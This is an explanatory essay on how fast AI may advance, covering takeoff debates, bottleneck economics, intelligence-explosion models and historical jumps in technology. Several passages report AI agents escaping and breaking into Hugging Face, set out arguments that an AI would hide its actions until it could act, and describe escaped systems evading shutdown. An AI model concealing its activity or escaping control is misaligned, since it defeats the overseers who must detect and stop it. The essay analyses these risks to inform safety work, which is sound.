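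Christiano's economic forecast has fared worse. He expected weaker AI to double world output over four years before anything more dramatic happened, and in 2021 he spoke of AI revenues probably in the trillions of dollars. For superintelligence in 2027 to fit that forecast, the world economy would have had to grow by about 19% a year since 2023, and it has not. If superintelligence did arrive in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast by his own test. Yudkowsky had predicted in their debate that regulation and slow institutions would keep AI's early abilities from showing up in GDP. So AI can improve continuously, as Christiano argued, without the long period of visible economic upheaval he expected first.

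### Warnings, rivals and defenders after a breach

If growth is continuous, slightly weaker models will have misbehaved in similar ways before a system escapes or leaks, and people will have had a chance to study them. Other developers will have systems nearly as strong, which defenders can use to find the escaped or leaked system and repair what it attacked. Christiano thinks such warnings have already come. He says the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but did not aim for full control or see people as obstacles.

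Yudkowsky argues that the last warnings might be missing. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would expect to get caught and so do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything might act immediately. The improvement between them could be small and gradual, yet nobody would see a mild version of the attack first. He also doubts that people would respond well to the warnings they did get, citing the slow expansion of vaccine production during the Covid pandemic.

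Similar tools give defenders less protection when progress is fast, because a lag of a few months matters much more once AI has sped up research. Defenders' tools may also lag behind the best existing systems, since companies can keep those systems for their own research.

Christiano is particularly worried about theft if a developer has slowed down for safety. The developer may finish a dangerous model and decide not to use it, but a less careful rival could steal the weights or the methods. The developer would then be in a close race, and waiting would become too risky. Christiano therefore wants developers to improve their security while they pause work on more capable AI.

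A pause could also fail because the company keeping it gives it up. In 2021 Christiano said he thought a sudden takeoff was very likely in one case, where people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, and then one day become willing. A company that kept its AI out of research for two years and then dropped the commitment would come close to this. It could start using a highly capable system for research all at once, without the years of gradual automation that his argument for a smooth takeoff depends on.

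## The view that AI will spread slowly whatever it can do

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how AI will improve, but both assume that a capable enough system would change the world soon after it was built. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, reject that assumption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades, and expect AI to take about as long.

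Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, by which they don't mean that it is unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they wrote that its effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. Neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's mind about their view, which makes it hard to test against news from AI companies. They suggest watching how quickly people adopt AI for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

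### From method to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages and expect each to have a different speed limit. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides on the essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and some approaches have to wait for better hardware |
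| Products | An AI code editor | Developers must make the method reliable and fit it to each line of work |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | People need time to learn what the product is good for |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change |

Turning a method into a product can take a long time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets a car drive in more conditions and collect the data for the next improvement. That process has taken more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

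Another example comes from hospitals, where a tool for predicting sepsis from the software company Epic missed two thirds of cases, though it had looked accurate in the company's own tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which couldn't help a doctor who hadn't yet noticed the illness. Because of failures like this, Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, insurers and courts to keep preferring simple statistical methods, some of them decades old, to newer ones that are hard to check.

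Adaptation takes longest. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. They had to learn how to do all of this by experiment.

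These limits are good reasons to expect slow change in hospitals and factories, but nearly all of them slow down people who want AI to work properly and who would bear the consequences of its mistakes.

### The slowest part of the job

Economists have separately argued that change will be slow because the least automated part of a process holds back the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI learns to do 90 of them instantly. The other 10 hours still need a person, so the project goes ten times as fast. Further improving the AI at its share of the work would save no more time. If AI could do 99 of the 100 hours, the project would go at most 100 times as fast.

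Programming is the best place to look for this effect, because AI has advanced furthest there. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, argue that AI has not made the profession obsolete. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, Narayanan divides the work into three roughly equal parts, which are deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. If writing code took no time, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan adds that the other two parts have grown to fill the time saved, and that the number of employed software engineers is still rising.

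The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the slow parts "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied key sectors of the US economy and found that, task by task, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Most of the benefit of automation therefore comes slowly, as machines keep improving after they take over a task. With a 3-point gap, a machine that starts out as productive as a worker becomes twice as productive as the worker after about 23 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that economic growth will speed up greatly only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

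*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models in which bottlenecks limit growth, but also one by Davidson and colleagues in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

A tenfold speed-up is also large by ordinary standards, and in AI research it could make a small lead decisive. The weak-link argument is a reason to doubt an unlimited explosion, but it still allows changes that most people would consider explosive. The limit also disappears once AI can do the remaining tenth of the work.

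*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking is the part of work humans will keep longest, and that it would be a bottleneck even if AI did 99% of everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of instructing and supervising AI systems. Mounk asked why AI could not learn these tasks too over the next three, five or ten years, perhaps in new companies designed around it. That seems to be the right question, and evidence from past automation can't answer it.

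### A panel's forecast of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey on when AI would be able to do most of this remaining work. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

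The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, they expect it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

The median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Without that condition, multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% sometime in the later 2050s.

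These dates are much later than those of the AI Futures Project, partly because the milestone is broader than AI research. The panel may also be too cautious. It answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, long before METR's November findings on Anthropic. The institute also asked the panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

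The forecast is mostly about what AI will be able to do, so it gives Narayanan and Kapoor only indirect support. Even if AI gained these abilities twenty years earlier than the panel forecast, Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that businesses would take decades to make full use of the technology.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case about safety on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They think power is what matters, and that talk of "superintelligence" hides this. People today have much the same brains and bodies as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. An AI system could likewise be extremely capable but have little power if nobody let it control money, machines or important decisions.

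They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, so they want to prevent capability from turning into power. Operators can give a system only the access it needs, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a set threshold. They also doubt that AI will do much better than people who use AI themselves, except at tasks like chess where speed decides the result. They predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that only changed opinions or raised more money for charity would not disprove the prediction about persuasion, which covers only acts against people's own interests.

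They think self-improvement would make little difference, because many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system and it can't remove them by improving its own design. But they admit in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and more likely so if AI learns to improve itself recursively. That caveat matters more now that METR has found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

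Since some failures will happen anyway, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can get powerful AI. A single leak of weights or a cheaper way to train models could defeat nonproliferation, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, they write that the models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions cause little delay.

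Their main precedent is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and getting better at distributing fixes, and governments did not restrict access to computers. The two authors similarly argue that screening orders for synthetic DNA helps protect against biological weapons whether or not an attacker used AI. They concede that for a time in the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today.

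If this view is right, most failures of a safety barrier would cause local damage that grows slowly and can be repaired. A company that broke a promise to go slowly would have a better model, but would still need to build products and find customers. Businesses that obtained stolen weights would still spend years changing how they work. An escaped agent would run into financial controls and security measures built to stop human criminals, and its early mistakes would probably expose it.

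### Escaped systems and attackers

The main objection is that an escaped system can act without anyone adopting it, much as Davidson expects systems that try to seize power to act without permission. An electric motor did nothing until a factory owner installed it, but an agent running on somebody else's server is already working. It can also skip the human checking that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats as the last bottleneck. Skipping it might lead to more errors, but harmful work often doesn't need to be reliable.

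Jones thinks weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow the benefits. A manufacturer needs every link in a supply chain to hold, so someone who wants to stop production has to break only one. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in their May 2026 essay that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their safety argument relies instead on defenders gaining as much from AI as attackers do. So a reader can accept their economics and reject their view of the risks, as the journalist Derek Thompson does. Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also disputes that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he mostly talks past them, because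 he treats self-improvement as central and they do not.

They gave a fuller reply in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. They now regard cyberattacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out on their own. They also say they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. This is a large concession because their original essay placed the risks mainly in deployment, and containment can fail before a company releases anything.

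They still think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change. The public learned about rogue agents while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and known methods of control would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. This is evidence that warnings can come early. But the public record contains only the escapes that somebody noticed, so it is weak evidence of how well an agent could hide.

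Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the Hugging Face incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. Institutions treated the worm as a lucky warning and prepared for deliberate attacks. The comparison supports the hope that societies can recover and learn, but the worm spread widely within hours.

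Recovery may also be harder when the intruder is an AI agent. Joshua Joseph, an AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that to shut one off, people would have to trace the harm to the agent, find the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible for it, and have some way to force the hardware to stop. If the agent were running in a foreign data centre, the US government might know exactly where it was and still have no practical way to turn it off.

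## Would AI that does AI research keep speeding up?

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their forecast of slow change is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which the AI Futures Project and Christiano both expect to happen. But self-improvement doesn't have to make progress keep speeding up. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, but they have still needed more and more researchers to keep chips improving at the same rate. The outcome depends on whether each round of improvement shortens or lengthens the time to the next.

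### The loop and its equation

A company with a fixed number of chips can use some of them to run AI researchers, which look for better algorithms, code and training methods (together called software). Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then look for further improvements. But researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each further gain takes more work.

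Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) analyse this loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved system to work almost at once, while better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. Their equation comes from the economics of innovation:

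dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. If A doubles, a developer might need only half as much compute to get the same result.

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. When λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is 1, a team of constant size adds the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

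As long as people do the research, E grows only when companies hire. Full automation links it to A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c · A^(λ−β). This rises along with A if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the "returns to research effort". When r is exactly 1, software improves at a constant percentage rate. Below 1, it keeps improving but takes longer and longer to double.

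In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β rather than for the ratio. If p stands for his exponent, then p is above 1 whenever the ratio r is, but the two numbers usually differ. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2.

The step from A to E is most reliable when better software makes AI cheaper to run. Better software may instead let a company train a more capable model on the same chips. In that case, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion, which they call potentially questionable.

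### Nine doublings

Averaging estimates from three fields of AI, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The growth rate then rises by 31% each time A doubles, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly as long as software improvements alone have recently taken to double training efficiency.

If λ were 0.7 and β were 1.0, r would be 0.7 and each doubling would take 23% longer than the one before. From the same starting point, the two cases soon look very different:

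| Doubling of software quality | Months needed if λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Months needed if λ = 0.7, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Sixth | 1.2 | 12.7 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 24 |
| All nine together | 17 | 107 |

In the first case, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. In the second, the same nine doublings take about nine years.

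The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. If both exponents in the first case were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. Software would have to improve more than 100,000-fold in that time, compared with less than 400-fold with the original exponents. The amount of improvement needed matters because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how much room for improvement is left.

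The example may also start too slowly. It begins at today's pace of research, but replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI ones could speed up research before any feedback loop took effect.

### What past research suggests about r

The exponents come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field. If effort doubles twice while software quality doubles three times, r is about 1.5.

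| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |

All three central estimates are above 1, but two of the intervals include values well below 1. An older estimate for computer chess is 0.83.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are poor. Counting papers on language models misses useful ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", which came from work on computer vision. For software quality, they had only an average growth rate, so they assumed steady progress.

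The individual exponents are even less reliable than the ratio. A λ of 1.40 means a hundred times as many researchers would make progress more than 600 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope the errors in λ and β largely cancel in the ratio. Even if the errors do cancel, the 17-month figure depends on the individual exponents, so it is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a forecast.

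They also tried to measure research effort directly, using OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while software became about three times as efficient each year. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort, r is roughly 0.96. This method leaves out research at universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so the true r could be higher.

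Other biases could make estimates of r too high or too low. Compute grew quickly throughout the period, and some apparent software improvements may have worked only because models were getting larger. If so, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main stage of training, such as teaching a model to use tools. The evidence therefore makes an acceleration plausible, but 1.39 is an uncertain estimate.

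### How long each round takes

In the faster example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so any number of doublings would fit into the first 19 months. If the equation held without limit, software would become infinitely good within that time.

Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject believes this would happen. He attributes the result to the equation's implicit assumption that improvements feed back into research continuously. In practice, research happens in rounds. A company trains a model, uses it for research, and builds the next model using the results. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term also used for epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

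He proves that capability can grow without limit by some fixed date only if two conditions both hold: the gains from successive rounds must add up to infinity, and the infinitely many rounds must take a finite total time. If every round takes at least a day, for example, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total gain is finite too.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would take four years.

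The time each generation takes can shrink towards zero without infinitely many generations fitting into a finite time. If the first generation takes three months, the second half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, then a thousand generations take almost two years and a million take about three and a half. The total keeps growing without limit as more generations are added.

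Now suppose that training a model always takes three months. The company then gets only four rounds of improvement a year, however large each one is. If that year's models are two, four, eight and sixteen times as good, each compared with the one before, the fourth is still more than a thousand times as good as the system the company started with. Growth like this is faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity.

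Three months is a realistic length for a large training run today, and some take longer. In the faster example, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months. If the AI doing the research improved only when a new model arrived every three months, and nothing else in the example changed, the first 370-fold improvement would take about 27 months instead of 17. So a fixed training cycle delays the acceleration but doesn't stop it.

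Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by using efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Rewriting the software around a model, such as the instructions and tools that make it an agent, can take only seconds. Ord expects repeated rewrites to soon stop helping if the model itself stays the same. The slower loops matter more, and they take months for a new training method and perhaps decades for a new way to manufacture chips.

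He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while machines replace people and rounds get shorter, then continue at a fast but constant exponential rate once rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even if automation only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

The theorem also implies that an explosion would be harder to recognise. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity if the pattern continued. The theorem's conditions concern the whole future course of the loop, so measurements over a few rounds cannot confirm or rule out unlimited growth. However, a company could measure and report its generation time, and Ord suggests that governments might require companies to do so.

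### Chips for experiments

The basic equation leaves out the chips that AI researchers need to test their ideas. In the AI Futures Project's model, a shortage of these chips soon limits how much automated coders can speed up research.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of compute, for instance through better-chosen and better-designed experiments. If σ is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress. If σ is zero, researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxi drivers and taxis.

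In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. Both times, they used wages, staff numbers, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to look at how the companies' mix of researchers and compute changed with the relative prices of the two.

Compute, measured in raw operations, became much cheaper relative to wages. The companies responded by spending a larger share of their research budgets on it, which implies that compute can easily replace labour. The estimated σ was 2.58.

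The other version counts experiments close in size to the company's best model. If each operation becomes ten times cheaper but the best model needs a hundred times as many operations, an experiment of that size costs ten times as much. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them. People usually do this only with something they cannot easily replace. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

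The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If they can, the first estimate is closer to the truth and an explosion remains possible. If useful experiments have to grow with the best models, more efficient software does not help, because it reduces the compute needed for the experiments and the models by the same proportion. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. AI researchers could still ease this limit by continually getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

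Twenty-seven yearly observations from four companies are too few to settle this. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but a change in the true ratio over the decade could badly distort Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

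Ho and Whitfill also consider the intermediate case where σ equals 1. Extra labour then always helps, but only in proportion to labour's share of research costs, which they put at about one third. This divides r by three, so even the estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

Even if compute limits progress, the limit may be high. Davidson's simplified formula capped output at fourfold, but Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a milder setting of the same kind of formula, with σ at about 0.83, and puts the ceiling at about 30 times today's pace of software progress, or a decade of progress in four months. The ceiling could be much lower if σ is close to zero.

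### Tasks that resist automation

Full automation is a strong assumption, and the argument about weak links implies that people could slow research down even if they did only a small part of it. But their share could shrink. If AI does 90% of the work this year, 99% next year and 99.9% the year after, the maximum speedup rises from ten times to a thousand times in two years, even though people are still needed.

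In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks of this kind do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads quickly enough. Their model includes hardware and the rest of the economy. Research in one industry helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Ord's objection applies here too, because each round of the feedback loop depends on factories and investment, so the rounds cannot keep getting shorter indefinitely. The result is better evidence that automation can overcome bottlenecks than it is for any particular date.

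In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to measure whether automation is spreading fast enough. He objects that the usual equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher, so that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

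In his model, software alone produces an explosion only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, but the remaining human tasks limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and its AI workforce doesn't grow.

For capability, he combined METR's measurements of the length of task AI can complete with the time skilled people needed for 96 of the test tasks. He estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work people still do. If people had 50 hours of work left in a project, one doubling would cut this to 20 hours and the next to 8. Even excluding the progress that came from extra compute, capability improves more than three times as fast as his condition requires.

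Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. This gives a ratio of 1.07, barely above the 1 needed for research to keep speeding up, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli ran simulations that drew each input at random from a plausible range, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The share was zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

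The capability result is probably less reliable than it looks, because performance on the test tasks may not predict performance on long research projects with no clear measure of success. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it doesn't address Whitfill and Wu's argument. The model does suggest that tasks that are hard to automate may be a smaller obstacle than slow growth in efficiency.

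### Crowded research, scarce data and uneven progress

Some research cannot go faster no matter how many researchers work on it, because an experiment has to finish before anyone can build on its result, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The basic equation leaves out this limit, so it implies that an infinite workforce would make infinite progress in five minutes.

Ho and Whitfill describe a model by the economist Philip Trammell that avoids this. In it, progress depends on both research effort and the existing quality of software, and neither can fully replace the other. With today's software, a sudden large increase in researchers can therefore speed up progress only so far. Chan and colleagues cite Trammell's July 2026 paper on the limits of parallel research when they warn that the standard equations may fail for very large workforces. Economists have tested those equations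 on economies that grow by a few percent a year. Nobody yet has good estimates for Trammell's version, which is harder to fit to data.

Data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of AI progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly solved this by letting models try problems and learn from whether their answers are correct. This method suits AI research well, because an agent can change code and quickly measure whether training gets faster. It is harder to use in biology, where feedback often comes from slow and expensive experiments.

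AI could therefore speed up its own development without improving as quickly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that make algorithms more efficient from the broad ones that matter for the economy, and only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. It would therefore be uncertain how much the abilities that matter most for damage would improve after a barrier fails. A system that is very good at improving algorithms would probably also be dangerous at hacking, which is another kind of programming, but might know little more than today's models about running a factory.

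Uneven progress can also stop the loop after a promising start. Suppose a training run needs two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. Total compute falls only from 100 units to 50.5, and further work on that process is almost worthless until the other improves. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", which anyone watching a single measure could mistake for the start of an explosion.

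### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or compute. They multiplied three quantities, whose product must exceed 1: the effect of research effort on software efficiency, the effect of efficiency on what models can do, and the effect of better models on research effort. They used existing data for the first two and calculated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9% per point.

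This means the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain progress on its own. If companies stopped hiring and buying chips, progress would gradually slow down. While they continue, the loop multiplies the effect of the new staff and chips. If the figures stay constant, every 1% of progress from new staff and chips leads to a further 0.6% through the loop, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. At 90% of the required strength, the total would be 10%. Progress could therefore become several times faster even if the loop never reached the threshold.

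Cunningham and colleagues say that the calculation is rough and based on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, and that the return has been rising. Their paper also came out before METR's November findings on Anthropic. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Money can also strengthen the loop, because a company with better AI earns more, buys more chips and uses them to build still better AI. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50% chance that software improvements alone could sustain an acceleration, about 65% for improvements in chip technology alone, and about 80% for the production of more chips. The two hardware routes are therefore more likely to sustain an acceleration, but they are slower because they depend on new chip designs and factories.

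### Running the loop on fewer chips

All these estimates are for leading developers with enormous data centres. A thief or an escaped system would usually have far fewer chips, and the equation gives an idea of how much slower its loop would be. If λ is 0.7, each doubling would take about five times as long with a tenth of the chips, so a first doubling that would take the developer 4.5 months would take a thief nearly two years. An escaped system with a thousandth of the chips would need about 47 years, and a shortage of compute for experiments could make this longer.

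If r is above 1, progress still accelerates with fewer chips, but the slow start matters more than the eventual acceleration. A system in this position would gain far more by copying the developer's next model than by doing its own research. A developer that abandons a promise to keep AI out of its research already has the chips, so the loop could speed up most quickly after this kind of failure.

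## Have technologies and AI models advanced in jumps?

A feedback loop of the kind Chan and colleagues describe accelerates gradually, so a jump in capability within days would probably have to come from another source. The history of technology gives a rough idea of how often large jumps happen.

### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. The researchers began with inventions that looked likely to have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each, they chose a measure, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical figures for it.

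They then converted each advance into years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now raises it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point.

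*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends, 20 of which had at least one jump equal to ten years' progress or more. There were 88 such jumps in all, but most broke trends that were too short or noisy to prove much. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor.

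Nuclear weapons made the most famous of these jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, a jump that AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. But it isn't clear that they gave any more explosive power for the money. In 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. Including development costs raises the bomb's figure to about $111,000. The comparison is biased towards TNT, perhaps heavily, because the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb.

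Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests that the jump in explosive power with nuclear weapons came from a gap between chemical and nuclear energy sources. People more often attribute it to the chain reaction, which needs a minimum amount of material to start. Per kilogram, even the weakest nuclear source holds about a thousand times as much energy as the best chemical one, and there is nothing in between, so engineers who moved from one to the other could hardly have avoided a jump. Nobody knows whether AI research has a similar gap ahead of it.

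Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. After their discovery in 1911, the highest temperature at which any known material worked rose by about 0.4 degrees a year, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit. The next year, a related material reached more than 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin, and the trend had risen to 5.7 degrees a year.

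This change of pace seems typical. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, we should expect more fast progress after a jump.

Some jumps happened because a technology had to pass a threshold before it could be used for the task being measured. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liner of 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Planes got faster every year without affecting the transatlantic record. In 1919, a plane with enough range crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, a jump equal to some 350 years of progress at the previous rate. Someone who had followed the speed and range of planes could have predicted the jump.

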